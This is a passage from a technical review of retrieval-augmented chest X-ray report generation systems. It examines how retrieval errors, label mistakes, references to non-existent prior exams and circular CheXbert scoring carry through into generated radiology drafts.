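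*Retrieval Augmented Chest X-Ray Report Generation using OpenAI GPT models* (Ranjit, Ganapathy and colleagues, 2023) describes CXR-RePaiR-Gen, which adds a language model after the retriever. The system searches CXR-PRO for the impressions closest to the X-ray and passes them to a GPT model with instructions to write a report. One of the models, text-davinci-003, handled only text, so it could reconcile or shorten the impressions but could not check them against the X-ray. If all three retrieved impressions described an enlarged heart, the prompt would contain no evidence to the contrary.

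With three retrieved items, the system achieved a RadGraph F1 of 0.106 on CXR-PRO using GPT-4 and 0.062 on the smaller MS-CXR collection using text-davinci-003, according to *Vision-Language Models for Medical Report Generation and Visual Question Answering* (2024). These scores are low, but they are for impressions, which are short and vary widely in wording, so comparing them with scores for findings sections would be unfair.

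### Choosing the training pairs by their facts

FactMM-RAG tackles false mismatches at the source. In *Fact-Aware Multimodal Retrieval Augmentation for Accurate Medical Radiology Report Generation*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use RadGraph to find other patients' reports that state much the same facts, and then train the retriever to treat those reports as correct answers too. For a report *q* and another report *d*, the factual similarity is

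*s*(*q*, *d*) = 2 × (number of shared RadGraph items) / (items in *q* + items in *d*)

A report qualifies if *s*(*q*, *d*) exceeds a threshold *δ*. Sun and colleagues also used a second threshold, based on how many of five common CheXbert findings have the same label in both reports. From the qualifying reports, they kept the two most similar for each X-ray and added the patient's own report. For each of these positives, *d*⁺, the loss is

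−log [ exp(*f*(*q*, *d*⁺) / *τ*) / ( exp(*f*(*q*, *d*⁺) / *τ*) + Σ exp(*f*(*q*, *d*⁻) / *τ*) ) ]

where *f* is cosine similarity, *τ* is 0.01 and the sum runs over the mismatched items *d*⁻ in the batch. Unlike the symmetric loss, this one runs only from the new X-ray to the stored items. Each stored item also has a single embedding for its image and report together, so a new X-ray can match an old one partly because the two images look alike.

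The earlier scoring example shows why the thresholds matter. The draft that wrongly denied the woman's effusion had a similarity of 0.77 to her own report when only terms were counted. An old report with the same wording would pass even the strictest RadGraph threshold in the experiments, 0.6, although it contradicts her report on the only abnormal finding. The two reports agree on four of the five CheXbert findings, so a label threshold of 1 would exclude the old report and a threshold of 0.4 would admit it. Keeping only the two most similar reports gives some protection, since a large collection probably contains a better match.

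Sun and colleagues tested label thresholds of 0, 0.4, 0.8 and 1 with RadGraph thresholds from 0.2 to 0.6. Raising the RadGraph threshold improved the results at first, but the gains levelled off because strict thresholds discarded many useful pairs. With the label threshold at 0, a high enough RadGraph threshold did about as well as the strictest label threshold. They don't state which thresholds they used for the final system.

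In use, the retriever passes the single closest report to LLaVA, a general vision-language model, which also receives the X-ray. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA separately with each retriever's reports. The table gives CheXbert F1 over the five common findings on MIMIC-CXR, first for the retrieved report alone and then for LLaVA's draft.

| Retriever | Retrieved report | Draft |
|---|---|---|
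| None | – | 0.496 |
| CLIP, trained on web pictures | 0.341 | 0.507 |
| GLoRIA, trained on X-rays | 0.346 | 0.476 |
| MedCLIP, trained with disease labels | 0.539 | 0.517 |
| Med-MARVEL, trained on patients' own pairs | 0.550 | 0.537 |
| FactMM-RAG | 0.605 | 0.602 |
| Oracle | 0.992 | 0.972 |

Med-MARVEL has the same encoder as FactMM-RAG but was not trained on the mined pairs, so the 0.065 difference in CheXbert F1 between their drafts is the best estimate of what the pairs contribute. With the pairs, RadGraph F1 rose less, from 0.237 to 0.257. On CheXpert, CheXbert F1 rose from 0.454 to 0.475 and RadGraph F1 stayed at 0.185. Retrieval did not always help, since drafts with GLoRIA's reports scored below those with no retrieval. ORGan, which plans its observations first and retrieves nothing, scored 0.541, higher than every retriever except FactMM-RAG.

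With FactMM-RAG as the retriever, LLaVA's drafts were no more accurate on these five findings than the retrieved reports, and with MedCLIP and Med-MARVEL they were slightly less accurate. With CLIP, which retrieved much poorer reports, the drafts scored about as well as with no report at all. Fine-tuning plausibly taught LLaVA to rely on each retriever roughly as much as its accuracy warranted. If so, the copying rate depends on both the retriever and the generator, and an error might do more damage in a system whose retriever is usually right.

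For each test X-ray, the oracle test chose the training report that agreed best with the radiologist's report. It scored 0.992, so the collection almost always held a report with the right five labels. For common findings, the main problem is therefore that the retriever picks the wrong reports, not that the collection lacks the right ones. The collection matched finer details less well, since even the oracle's reports had a RadGraph F1 of only 0.429.

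FactMM-RAG's retrieval and drafts improved together during training. Sun and colleagues measured retrieval by mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the position of the first report that meets the similarity thresholds. It rose from about 0.04 to about 0.07. An X-ray scores 1 when the first report retrieved for it qualifies, so this can have happened for at most about 7% of the X-rays. LLaVA receives only that first report.

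RadGraph and CheXbert select the training pairs and also score the drafts, which is the main reason for caution. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that radiologists should take part in both steps. The scores can miss errors. In one of the paper's examples, the radiologist described small effusions on both sides and the retrieved report mentioned fluid on both sides, but the draft reported only the left effusion. All the CheXbert labels matched despite the omission.

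### Alignment as an extra loss in the generator

Some generators use contrastive training without retrieving anything. They learn to write reports word by word in the usual way, while an additional loss pulls the generator's representation of an image towards that image's report and away from others. *Weakly Supervised Contrastive Learning for Chest X-Ray Report Generation* (2021) took this approach and improved on earlier methods in both clinical correctness and wording.

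In a retriever, a false mismatch can give the generator an identifiable sentence about another patient, and an engineer who keeps the retrieved text can trace the error. In the extra loss, it changes the generator's weights, so it may blur the difference between two conditions but leaves no text to inspect. Sloan and colleagues describe how the 2021 system clusters the reports and picks "hard" mismatches from the same cluster as the reference report. These force the generator to learn fine distinctions, but they are also the reports most likely to be true of the image, so the method needs a way to tell real mismatches from false ones.

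### How a labelling error becomes a retrieval error

Both X-REM and FactMM-RAG depend on software that reads reports, so its mistakes can enter the training. Suppose a labelling program, like the older one in the CheXbert paper, records a fracture where the report denies one. A system that matches reports by this label will pair X-rays of broken ribs with reports that deny a fracture, and training will pull their embeddings together. FactMM-RAG uses two mined reports and the patient's own as positives for each X-ray, so one bad match makes up a third of them. Random mistakes would largely cancel out over thousands of examples, but a program that misreads a common phrase makes the same mistake each time.

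Correcting the label in the database or proofreading the reports afterwards would not repair the retriever, because the error is now in the encoders. New X-rays with fractures will still be embedded near the wrong reports until engineers mine the pairs again, retrain the model and recompute the stored embeddings. Sun and colleagues varied the thresholds but did not insert wrong pairs, so their results don't show how large the effect is. Automatic scores could also hide it. If the same labeller scores the draft, it will count a sentence that denies the fracture as reporting one.

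## Errors already in the source reports

Even when labelling software doesn't misread it, a correct report can mislead if it is reused for another patient. Suppose the retriever matches the woman with the small left effusion to another patient's old report, which reads "small left pleural effusion, unchanged". The finding is right, but if she has never had an X-ray before, "unchanged" is false. A physician who believes it may assume that the fluid has been there for months when it is new.

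### How common the references are

Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022), in *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, searched MIMIC-CXR for 18 keywords that can signal a reference to a prior exam, such as "unchanged", "stable" and "interval", and found at least one in 173,822 reports (76.3%). The share of reports that actually refer to a prior exam is probably somewhat lower, because the most common keyword, "change", also occurs in phrases like "degenerative changes", which don't compare exams. But "unchanged" alone appeared in 28.5% of reports.

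Systems trained on these reports learned to write the same way about patients whose earlier images they had never seen. In one example, CXR-RePaiR returned a statement that heart enlargement "may have progressed", while the generators R2Gen and M² Trans described contours in the chest as "stable" and "unchanged".

*Pragmatic Radiology Report Generation* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) lists other things besides comparisons that a model can't infer from an X-ray, including earlier procedures, recommendations and messages between doctors. In one of its examples, the report notes that the radiologist passed on the findings at 12:57 p.m. If a model copied that sentence into another patient's draft, the draft would record a message that nobody sent.

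Whether a report explicitly rules out a condition may depend on why the doctor ordered the exam. Among patients without a pneumothorax, radiologists explicitly ruled it out in 42.7% of reports when the stated reason for the exam mentioned it, and in 9.1% when it did not. The negative statements in a retrieved report therefore partly reflect the reason for another patient's exam.

### Two ways to clean a report

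Ramesh and colleagues tried two methods of removing references to prior exams. In the first, FilBERT, a small language model pretrained on biomedical text, flags sentences that refer to an earlier exam, and GPT-3 rewrites only those. The filter mainly reduced cost, which the researchers estimated at $92,000 for running GPT-3 on every sentence and $16,560 for running it on the flagged ones.

The second method, GILBERT, rewrites nothing. It marks each word "keep" or "remove" and deletes the ones marked "remove".

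The researchers trained and tested both methods on 103 reports that they had edited by hand. They compared the words each method removed with those the human editors removed, and GILBERT had an F1 of 0.84 against 0.56 for the two-step method. This measure somewhat favours deletion, since a good rewrite may drop or replace words that an editor would have kept. They chose GILBERT, which also needed less computation, and ran it on 226,759 reports to make MIMIC-PRO, which Nguyen and colleagues call CXR-PRO.

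The number of keyword instances fell 68%, from 259,376 to 82,074, but these counts are rough. The rows for individual keywords add up to 260,069 and 79,232, and "interval" and "increased" have identical counts, which looks like a copying mistake. The later table also has only 15,019 instances of "interval", although the earlier search found the word in 42,124 reports. A reduction of about two-thirds is still a reasonable estimate.

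Some of the remaining instances are harmless, like "degenerative changes". Others are not, since "unchanged" still occurs 12,956 times.

### What cleaning breaks

Removing a comparison can leave a sentence with no finding. GILBERT shortened "The cardiomediastinal and hilar contours are unchanged" to the fragment "The cardiomediastinal and hilar contours", while the human editors removed the whole sentence. Neither edit indicates whether the contours are normal, because the original sentence didn't include that information.

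In a second, more worrying example, the original report described an abnormality where doctors had earlier placed markers for radiotherapy. The radiologist wrote that it might be due to radiation, but that a recurrence of cancer could not be excluded. GILBERT deleted the radiation explanation and the word "recurrence", leaving "however, of malignancy cannot be excluded". The cleaned entry is misleading because it mentions only cancer, whereas the original also gave a harmless explanation.

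Nguyen and colleagues measured this kind of damage by running CheXbert on 160 sentences before and after cleaning and comparing the labels. For GILBERT, the F1 was 0.915 for positive findings and 0.846 for negative ones, so either the cleaning changed some findings or CheXbert mislabelled some of the new wording.

Their own method gives a language model, Flan-T5, seven instructions one at a time, including one that changes "resolved opacities" to "no opacities". On its own this did worse than GILBERT, at 0.855 and 0.821. They then added a safeguard that cancels any edit that changes a CheXbert label, which brings the agreement to 1 by design. The safeguard can't protect details that CheXbert doesn't label, such as the possible effect of radiation in the cancer example. The cleaning also left prior-exam wording in 30.5% of training reports, down from 52.6%, and GILBERT did slightly better.

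A sentence such as "Heart size is stable" can't be repaired from the text alone, because it doesn't give the heart's size. For the test reports, Ramesh and colleagues had a radiologist and two medical students remove or rewrite references to earlier exams by hand, and told them to describe the heart's current state in such cases. Doing the same for the whole collection would be a huge job.

### How much of it reaches the drafts

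Ramesh and colleagues retrained CXR-RePaiR on MIMIC-PRO to produce CXR-ReDonE. Its best BERTScore, which uses embeddings to measure similarity in meaning, was 0.2351, compared with 0.2292 after training on the original reports. They call this a 2.57% absolute improvement, but 2.57% is the relative improvement, and the absolute gain is 0.0059. The best RadGraph F1 rose from 0.1083 to 0.1112.

Both gains are small. The reference reports also had no comparison wording, so a draft could score slightly higher just by omitting it. The scores also don't measure how many comparisons remain in the drafts.

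Nguyen and colleagues used a keyword search to look for all the kinds of information that a model can't infer from the image. They found such wording in 75.6% of CXR-RePaiR's drafts and 51.8% of CXR-ReDonE's. A system that copies sentences will also copy whatever the cleaning missed. One of CXR-ReDonE's printed drafts mentions "a known right hilar mass". The word "known" wasn't on the keyword list, but it implies knowledge of the patient's history.

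The two systems differ in more than their training reports, so the drop from 75.6% to 51.8% isn't due only to cleaning. Nguyen and colleagues ran a better test by training the same generator, based on the language model LLaMA, once on original impressions and once on cleaned ones. The generator received a list of findings from an image classifier and the stated reason for the exam.

| Training reports | Input includes reason for exam | Drafts with prior-exam wording | CheXbert F1, five common findings |
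|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | 23.5% | 0.404 |
| Cleaned | Yes | 13.0% | 0.427 |
| Cleaned | No | 7.2% | 0.417 |

Cleaning the training text nearly halved the references to earlier exams without reducing accuracy on the common findings. This is good evidence that the drafts get this wording from the source reports, because only the training text changed between the first two rows. Leaving out the reason for the exam reduced the references further, since doctors often mention earlier exams there and the generator repeats them. Some of those mentions are true. One draft described the removal of a chest tube after the doctor had written that the patient's catheter came out the day before.

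### Correcting the generator instead

An alternative is to leave the training collection alone and teach the finished generator to avoid the wording. Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, did this with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one better than the other. Here, the worse answer was an original MIMIC-CXR report that mentioned a comparison, and the better one was the same report after GPT-4 had edited it. There were 19,806 pairs. For each pair, the loss is

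−log *σ*( *β* [ Δ(edited) − Δ(original) ] )

Δ is the change in a report's log-probability since training began, *σ* is a function that converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and *β* was 0.1. At the start, Δ is zero for both the edited and the original report, and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the edited report's log-probability by 5 and lowers the original's by 5, the loss falls to 0.31.

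The original and edited reports share most of their lines, so the standard loss may also penalize correct sentences in the original. The researchers therefore tried giving the shared lines half weight or no weight. For comparison, they fine-tuned the generator in the ordinary way on the edited reports alone.

| Model | Lines per draft with prior-exam wording | Drafts with any such line | RadGraph F1 | Drafts with a major error |
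|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.34 | 51.6% | 0.192 | 64% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.28 | 56.0% | 0.252 | 61% |
| DPO, all lines equal | 0.42 | 27.4% | 0.193 | 64% |
| DPO, shared lines at half weight | 0.28 | 20.9% | 0.176 | 85% |
| DPO, shared lines ignored | 0.39 | 25.2% | 0.195 | 70% |

The first three columns come from 1,383 test studies, and RadGraph F1 was scored against GPT-4's edited reports. The last column comes from a radiologist or radiology resident who read drafts for 33 studies without knowing which model wrote them. DPO cut the references by a factor of about three to five. The version that removed the most also had major errors in the most drafts, 28 of 33, compared with 21 for the starting model. That sample is too small to be conclusive, but RadGraph F1 also fell.

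Banerjee and colleagues conclude that better data alone can't stop references to prior exams and that the DPO loss is necessary. Their numbers don't quite support this. They had deliberately picked reports with comparisons, and GPT-4 removed only about 60% of the references. The edited training reports still contained 23,169 lines with prior-exam wording, or 1.17 per report. The fine-tuned model wrote 1.28 per draft, about what we would expect from training on those reports.

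The experiment shows that partially cleaning comparison-heavy reports doesn't work. This doesn't contradict the LLaMA result, where cleaning helped. DPO probably tolerates poor editing better because it learns from the difference between two reports, so a reference that GPT-4 left in both has little effect.

DPO also does not alter the knowledge base. Banerjee and colleagues' generator did not use retrieval, so its input never included another patient's report containing the word "unchanged". Whether DPO would still suppress comparison wording if the generator retrieved such reports is an open question. RA-RRG, which retrieves key phrases, also suppresses comparison wording.

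### Wrong labels from correct reports

Many systems use disease labels to choose training pairs or select reports. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, asked two radiologists to check such labels against 120 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and 120 from CheXpert. All the labels came from the older rule-based labeller. The table gives the percentage of labels that each radiologist accepted.

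| Label | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | 85 and 80 | 85 and 75 |
| Enlarged heart | 80 and 95 | 50 and 65 |
| Pleural effusion | 55 and 70 | 70 and 65 |
| Pneumonia | 45 and 40 | 35 and 15 |
| Pneumothorax | 30 and 40 | 20 and 40 |
| Lung cancer | 15 and 30 | 30 and 40 |
| All | 52 and 59 | 49 and 50 |

Each label had 20 images from each collection, regardless of how common the label is in practice, so the totals are not error rates for the whole collections. Some of the disagreement also comes from images that are hard to interpret. The two radiologists gave different verdicts on about 20% of the cases, mostly for subtle conditions.

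But when at least one of the radiologists rejected a CheXpert label, the original report usually supported the radiologist. This happened in 64 of 70 cases, and in 61 of 71 for MIMIC-CXR, although the paper's three categories for MIMIC-CXR add up to 74. So the reports were usually right, and the software had misread them. In one report, the radiologist had written that there was no consolidation "to suggest pneumonia", and the software recorded pneumonia.

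These errors would affect a system that groups or selects reports by label, but not one that stores only their text. The percentages don't apply to CheXbert, a newer labeller. Smit and colleagues measured 0.798 for it, but that figure isn't comparable with these percentages because it is agreement with expert readings of the reports.

Labels assigned by people may need checking too. *CLEAR* (2025) used GPT-4o to relabel MIMIC-CXR reports that radiologists had already annotated. Where GPT-4o's labels differed from the existing ones, a radiologist annotated the report again from scratch. The work took about a month and produced 550 finished reports.

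Raghaw and colleagues corrupted the labels that CliQ-RRG uses in training to determine which images and reports match. Their test shows how the damage from wrong labels grows.

| Labels corrupted | F1 of the disease classifier | RadGraph F1 of the output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.505 | 0.325 |
| 10% | 0.481 | 0.314 |
| 20% | 0.446 | 0.291 |
| 30% | 0.402 | 0.256 |

The first 10% of corrupted labels lowered RadGraph F1 by 0.011, the next 10% by 0.023 and the last 10% by 0.035. A few bad pairs may have little effect on a system because the good ones outweigh them, but performance may then fall quickly as more are added. These figures don't show how much the radiologists' disagreement rates would lower the score, because the starting labels already contained errors and artificial corruption may not reproduce a real labeller's repeated mistakes.

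### Errors counted at the source but not followed further

The available audits give error rates for radiologists' own text and for language-model rewrites of it, but they don't measure how those errors affect the drafts.

In *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework for Precise and Efficient Radiology Report*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for errors in 1,000 reports from MIMIC-III, a related hospital database. The sample had equal numbers of X-ray, ultrasound, CT and MRI reports. One language model removed headers and other irrelevant text, then a stronger one listed possible errors and reviewed its own list. Of the 88 reports it flagged, physicians confirmed errors in 14, or 1.4% of the sample. Two of the 14 were chest X-ray reports. Physicians also confirmed two errors in 300 reports from CheXpert and two in 300 from IU X-ray, which the paper calls Open-i.

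These figures are minimums because nobody read the reports that the software passed or looked at the images. A fluent, consistent report of the wrong finding would count as correct. The 3–5% discrepancy rate among radiologists that Sloan and colleagues cite is a better guide to that kind of mistake. By either measure, errors in the source reports are much rarer than references to prior exams.

Rewriting also adds errors. *MMRad-22K* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used a language model, DeepSeek-v3, to turn question-and-answer records about 21,994 chest X-ray studies into short observations about each region of the chest. The same model then checked the observations and revised about 14% of them: about 9% left something out, 4% contained an unsupported statement and 1% didn't match the marked area of the image. The real error rate may be higher, since a model can miss its own mistakes.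 A second model compared the observations with the radiologists' reports and flagged about 2% of cases, which went to clinicians.

Two clinicians rated 900 of the finished cases. Both scored accuracy at least four out of five in 96.7% of cases, but scored completeness that high in only 83.3%. The checks evidently handled false statements better than omissions, partly because the question-and-answer records did not cover some secondary findings in the reports.

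Training on the finished material still helped. A generator that first wrote these observations and produced matching image details scored 0.187 on RadGraph for clinical terms, compared with 0.112 for one trained to write the report directly. The researchers didn't train a generator on the uncorrected observations, so the results don't show how much the 14% mattered.

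## Experiments that vary the quality of the guidance

Researchers can find out how errors in the guidance affect the drafts by improving or degrading the guidance and measuring the change, or by comparing the retrieved text with the resulting draft. LaB-RAG takes the first approach. Its system relies on disease labels predicted from the X-ray, and the experiment replaced these with labels from the radiologist's own report.

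### How LaB-RAG uses labels

In *LaB-RAG*, small classifiers label the X-ray, and a general language model writes the report without access to the image. An encoder trained on X-rays first turns the image into an embedding. Fourteen logistic regressions, one for each CheXbert label, then predict which labels are positive. Each regression multiplies every number in the embedding by a learned weight and converts the total into a probability. If no label is positive, the system uses "other".

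Next, the system ranks old studies by how similar their images are to the new X-ray. A filter discards every study whose positive labels don't exactly match the predicted ones. The reports from the five most similar remaining studies go into the prompt, each with its positive labels above it. The prompt ends with the predicted labels for the new X-ray, and the language model Mistral-7B writes a report to match them.

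If the classifiers predict only "pleural effusion" for the woman with the small left effusion, the filter discards the old report that also mentions an enlarged heart. But if they wrongly predict an enlarged heart as well, the filter keeps only reports with both findings. All five examples then describe an enlarged heart, and the prompt lists it as a label, so *r*, the chance that the retrieved text contains the false finding, is close to 1. If the classifiers miss the effusion, the filter discards every report that describes one.

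Such mistakes must be common for some conditions. On MIMIC-CXR, the classifiers had an F1 of 0.79 for medical devices and 0.73 for pleural effusion, but only 0.12 for pneumothorax, 0.09 for fractures and 0.04 for both pneumonia and lung lesions.

The labels still helped on average. On 2,347 MIMIC-CXR test studies, retrieval by image similarity alone gave a CheXbert F1 of 0.409 for the findings section. Adding the filter raised it to 0.504, putting labels in the prompt without the filter raised it to 0.497, and doing both raised it to 0.524. RadGraph F1 stayed between 0.183 and 0.190.

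A looser filter, which only ranks reports with more shared labels higher, scored 0.513. The developers infer that Mistral can pick out the relevant parts of examples whose labels don't quite match. Alternatively, Mistral may just write up the labels at the end of the prompt and borrow the examples' wording.

Replacing the X-ray encoder with one trained on everyday photographs also degraded the guidance, though less drastically than the deliberately mismatched reports in later experiments. CheXbert F1 fell from 0.524 to 0.430. Both the search and the classifiers use the encoder's embeddings, so the drop could come from worse examples, worse labels or both.

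### Correct labels and a circular score

For the oracle test, the developers replaced LaB-RAG's predicted labels with labels that software extracted from the reference report. They ran the test once with CheXbert and once with the older rule-based labeller from CheXpert. They also repeated it on CheXpert Plus, a version of the Stanford collection that includes the reports. The table shows the scores for findings sections.

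| Source of the labels | MIMIC-CXR, CheXbert F1 | MIMIC-CXR, RadGraph F1 | CheXpert Plus, CheXbert F1 | CheXpert Plus, RadGraph F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted from the X-ray | 0.524 | 0.187 | 0.451 | 0.200 |
| Reference report, older labeller | 0.741 | 0.211 | 0.721 | 0.225 |
| Reference report, CheXbert | 0.942 | 0.219 | 0.939 | 0.244 |

The CheXpert Plus figures come from only 61 studies, so the MIMIC-CXR figures deserve more weight. In both collections, CheXbert F1 came close to its maximum with CheXbert's labels, while RadGraph F1 rose by only 0.03 to 0.04.

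The CheXbert result is circular because CheXbert both supplies the findings for the prompt and labels the draft for scoring. For example, if CheXbert labels the reference report as having a pleural effusion, the system puts "pleural effusion" in the prompt, and Mistral writes a sentence about an effusion. CheXbert then labels that sentence, and the score compares the two labels. If CheXbert had mistakenly labeled the reference as having a fracture that the radiologist ruled out, the draft would report a fracture and get full credit for it, while a draft that correctly ruled out the fracture would lose credit.

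When the labels came from the older labeller, applied to the same reference reports, about half of the gain in CheXbert F1 on MIMIC-CXR disappeared, but only a quarter of the much smaller RadGraph gain. Part of the loss occurs because the older labeller makes more mistakes, and the rest because CheXbert is no longer being compared with itself. The test can't separate these two effects, so it gives only a rough idea of how much the self-comparison inflated the gain.

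A milder version of the problem affects LaB-RAG's ordinary results, because its classifiers learn from CheXbert labels and CheXbert also scores its drafts. On MIMIC-CXR findings, LaB-RAG scored higher than CXRMate, a generator trained specifically for X-ray reports, on CheXbert F1 (0.524 versus 0.469) but lower on RadGraph F1 (0.187 versus 0.247).

The oracle test is better evidence about the generator than about report quality. Mistral passed on almost all the labels it received. Without the image, it could not check them, so it would presumably have passed on wrong labels almost as reliably. It might have left out a wrong label that the retrieved examples contradicted, but the filter removes most such examples.

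The small RadGraph gain shows how much the 14 labels leave out. In one example, the radiologist described a PICC, a line that runs from the arm to a large vein near the heart, with its tip in the upper part of that vein. LaB-RAG's draft described a line inserted through the neck, with its tip in the lower part. Both texts have a positive label for medical devices, so the draft's CheXbert F1 was a perfect 1, but its RadGraph F1 was 0.48. Mistral did not receive the image, so it must have taken the neck line from another patient's report or generated it without a source.

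Labels improved impressions more, with the oracle raising RadGraph F1 on MIMIC-CXR from 0.143 to 0.224. Impressions are short and focus on the main diagnoses, which the labels are more likely to cover. For findings, a well-chosen report is probably far more informative than a correct set of labels. The best available reports in FactMM-RAG's oracle test had a RadGraph F1 of 0.429, although that study used a different selection of cases.

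### Following phrases into the report

Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026) scored the retrieved text and the finished report separately in *RA-RRG*, so their results show what the writing step changed. Their knowledge base holds short phrases such as "mild cardiomegaly" (an enlarged heart) and "no pneumothorax". They made these phrases by using RadGraph to mark the clinical terms in each report and a set of rules to join linked terms into rough phrases. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, then used the rough phrases and the original report to write a clean list, leaving out comparisons with earlier exams. The 269,241 training images have about seven phrases each, and the database holds 243,064 distinct phrases.

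This step can create wrong entries. In a printed example, the radiologist wrote that the borders of the heart and the central chest "remain minimally changged". Llama turned this into "cardiac and mediastinal borders unremarkable", although the original doesn't say whether they were normal. The same report described a dark area that could be air under the skin or a pneumothorax. Llama stored the two possibilities as separate phrases, so the retriever can return the possible pneumothorax without the less serious alternative.

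For a new X-ray, the retriever produces 50 candidate embeddings at once, each with a probability that it represents a real finding. It keeps the candidates with a probability above 0.4 and looks up the stored phrase closest to each. During training, the system has to decide which candidate should stand for which of the radiologist's phrases. It uses the Hungarian algorithm, a standard way to find the best overall pairing, with a cost for each pair of

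−(0.5 × selection probability + cosine similarity)

Training then makes the paired candidates more likely to be selected and moves their embeddings closer to those of their phrases. An additional contrastive loss gives partial credit to phrases with similar embeddings, which reduces false mismatches.

Finally, GPT-4o turns the phrases into a report without seeing the X-ray. To score the text before this step, Park and colleagues joined the phrases with full stops. They pooled all 14 CheXbert labels across the MIMIC-CXR test images.

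| Score | Retrieved phrases | Finished report |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (share of positive labels that match the reference) | 0.517 | 0.519 |
| Recall (share of the reference's positive labels found) | 0.681 | 0.671 |
| CheXbert F1 | 0.588 | 0.585 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.257 | 0.267 |

About 48% of the positive labels had no match in the radiologist's report, both before and after GPT-4o wrote its report. GPT-4o removed a net 2% of these unmatched labels and 1.5% of the matched ones (calculated from the table). Park and colleagues conclude that most retrieval errors reach the final report.

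GPT-4o had only the phrases to work from, so it is unlikely to have removed some errors and added about as many new ones, which these totals would hide. Replacing it with a much smaller Llama model also made little difference, giving a CheXbert F1 of 0.582 and a RadGraph F1 of 0.258. In the earlier equation, the copying rate *c* is close to 1, and a better writer would not lower it without access to the image.

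The printed examples are consistent with this. In one, the radiologist reported low lung volumes and no pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs). The retriever returned "hyperinflated lung volumes" and "mild interstitial pulmonary edema", and both went into the report. In another, Park and colleagues traced the phrase "pulmonary vascular congestion" into a report although the radiologist hadn't mentioned it. They count this as a false positive, but the radiologist had described moderate edema, which often accompanies congestion. So some of the 48% may be true findings that the radiologist left out, but no radiologist checked the drafts.

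Park and colleagues also broke down the retrieved phrases by label. The last column of the table below is recall divided by precision, which equals the number of positive labels retrieved for each positive label in the reference reports.

| Label | Recall | Precision | Retrieved per reference label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 0.895 | 0.604 | 1.5 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.844 | 0.602 | 1.4 |
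| Edema | 0.744 | 0.390 | 1.9 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.615 | 0.277 | 2.2 |
| Lung lesion | 0.191 | 0.313 | 0.6 |
| Fracture | 0.191 | 0.201 | 1.0 |

They interpret these results as over-retrieval of common findings and under-retrieval of rare ones, which fits effusions and lung lesions but not every label. The retriever returned fractures about as often as radiologists reported them, but four out of five were for X-rays on which radiologists had reported no fracture. Pneumothorax is also uncommon, but the retriever returned it more than twice as often as it should have. A skewed knowledge base can therefore cause false alarms about rare conditions as well as omissions.

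### Storing sentences or phrases

For comparison, Park and colleagues built a version of RA-RRG that stored and retrieved whole sentences. The word "unchanged" appeared in 73.46% of its drafts, against 0.03% for the full system. Ramesh and colleagues found the word in 28.5% of the MIMIC-CXR reports themselves. The sentence version's rate is probably higher because each draft joins sentences from several patients' reports, and only one of those sentences has to contain the word.

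The size of the stored text doesn't fully explain the difference. The sentence version had no language model to write the final report and used only one of the two image encoders. In the full system, Llama removed comparisons during extraction, and GPT-4o was instructed to avoid them when writing. Either step would reduce the number of comparisons, whatever the length of the stored items.

Some of the remaining uses of comparison words are harmless. "Increased" still appeared in 19.1% of RA-RRG's drafts, but about a third of its occurrences were in the phrase "increased interstitial marking", which describes a single image.

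A fairer comparison kept one image encoder throughout and left out the final writing step.

| Stored text | CheXbert macro-F1 | RadGraph F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sentences | 0.377 | 0.243 |
| Rough phrases from RadGraph | 0.401 | 0.236 |
| Phrases cleaned by Llama | 0.412 | 0.256 |

F1 pooled over all labels barely changed, at 0.573 for sentences and 0.572 for the cleaned phrases, so the gain in macro-F1 came mainly from rarer labels. One likely reason for the gain is that a sentence often covers several findings, so retrieving it for one finding brings in the others too. The improvement is much smaller than the effect on comparison wording.

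### Examples that teach wording

Retrieved reports can also show a generator how radiologists at a particular hospital write. *Case-matched retrieval improves textual alignment of LLM-generated radiology impressions* (Sorin, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested this at the Mayo Clinic with reports on CT scans of the lung arteries, which doctors order to look for blood clots. Two language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, wrote the impression from the radiologist's findings without seeing the scans.

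Sorin and colleagues gave the models no examples, a fixed set of randomly chosen examples, or the examples whose findings most resembled the new case. They used 11,399 reports for retrieval and 599 for testing. Random examples raised the scores somewhat, and matched ones raised them further at every setting. For GPT-4o, ROUGE-1, which measures overlap in single words, rose from 0.35–0.37 with no examples to 0.44–0.47 with matched ones, depending on the setting. The best results came with ten examples, the most they tried.

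The random examples serve as a control because they teach the general format without resembling the case. The extra gain from matching must therefore come from the content or wording of similar reports. In the outputs printed in the paper, much of that gain comes from wording. For one scan, the radiologist's impression was "Negative for acute pulmonary embolism" and "No acute findings". With matched examples, GPT-4o reproduced it exactly. Without examples, it also correctly reported no clot, but it added details such as old calcified spots in the lungs, which lowered its score.

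These results therefore can't show whether matched examples make impressions more accurate. A radiologist reviewed the 50 lowest-scoring impressions from each model and identified unsupported findings in five from GPT-4o and nine from Llama. The most common fault was poor prioritisation or redundant detail in GPT-4o's impressions, and truncated or malformed text in Llama's. The review didn't establish whether any unsupported findings came from a retrieved example, and rates among the lowest-scoring impressions don't apply to the rest.

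The researchers also split the collection by report rather than by patient, so a few patients could have reports in both the retrieval and test sets, which may have slightly favoured retrieval.

### When more retrieval helps

The Mayo models were given the correct findings, so an extra example could improve the wording without supplying any facts. When the retrieved reports have to supply the facts, the effect of adding more reports depends on how the generator combines them.

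Lin, Ding and colleagues (*MonteRET*, 2026) varied the number of reports retrieved for each chest CT scan from one to ten and got the best overall results with ten. Their system first drafts a report from the scan. For each of ten regions of the chest, a classifier then predicts which of 18 conditions are present, and the system retrieves old reports with similar predictions. It reranks these by how well their text matches the region's image features. A language model, instructed to decide whether each condition is present by a majority vote of the retrieved reports, revises the draft.

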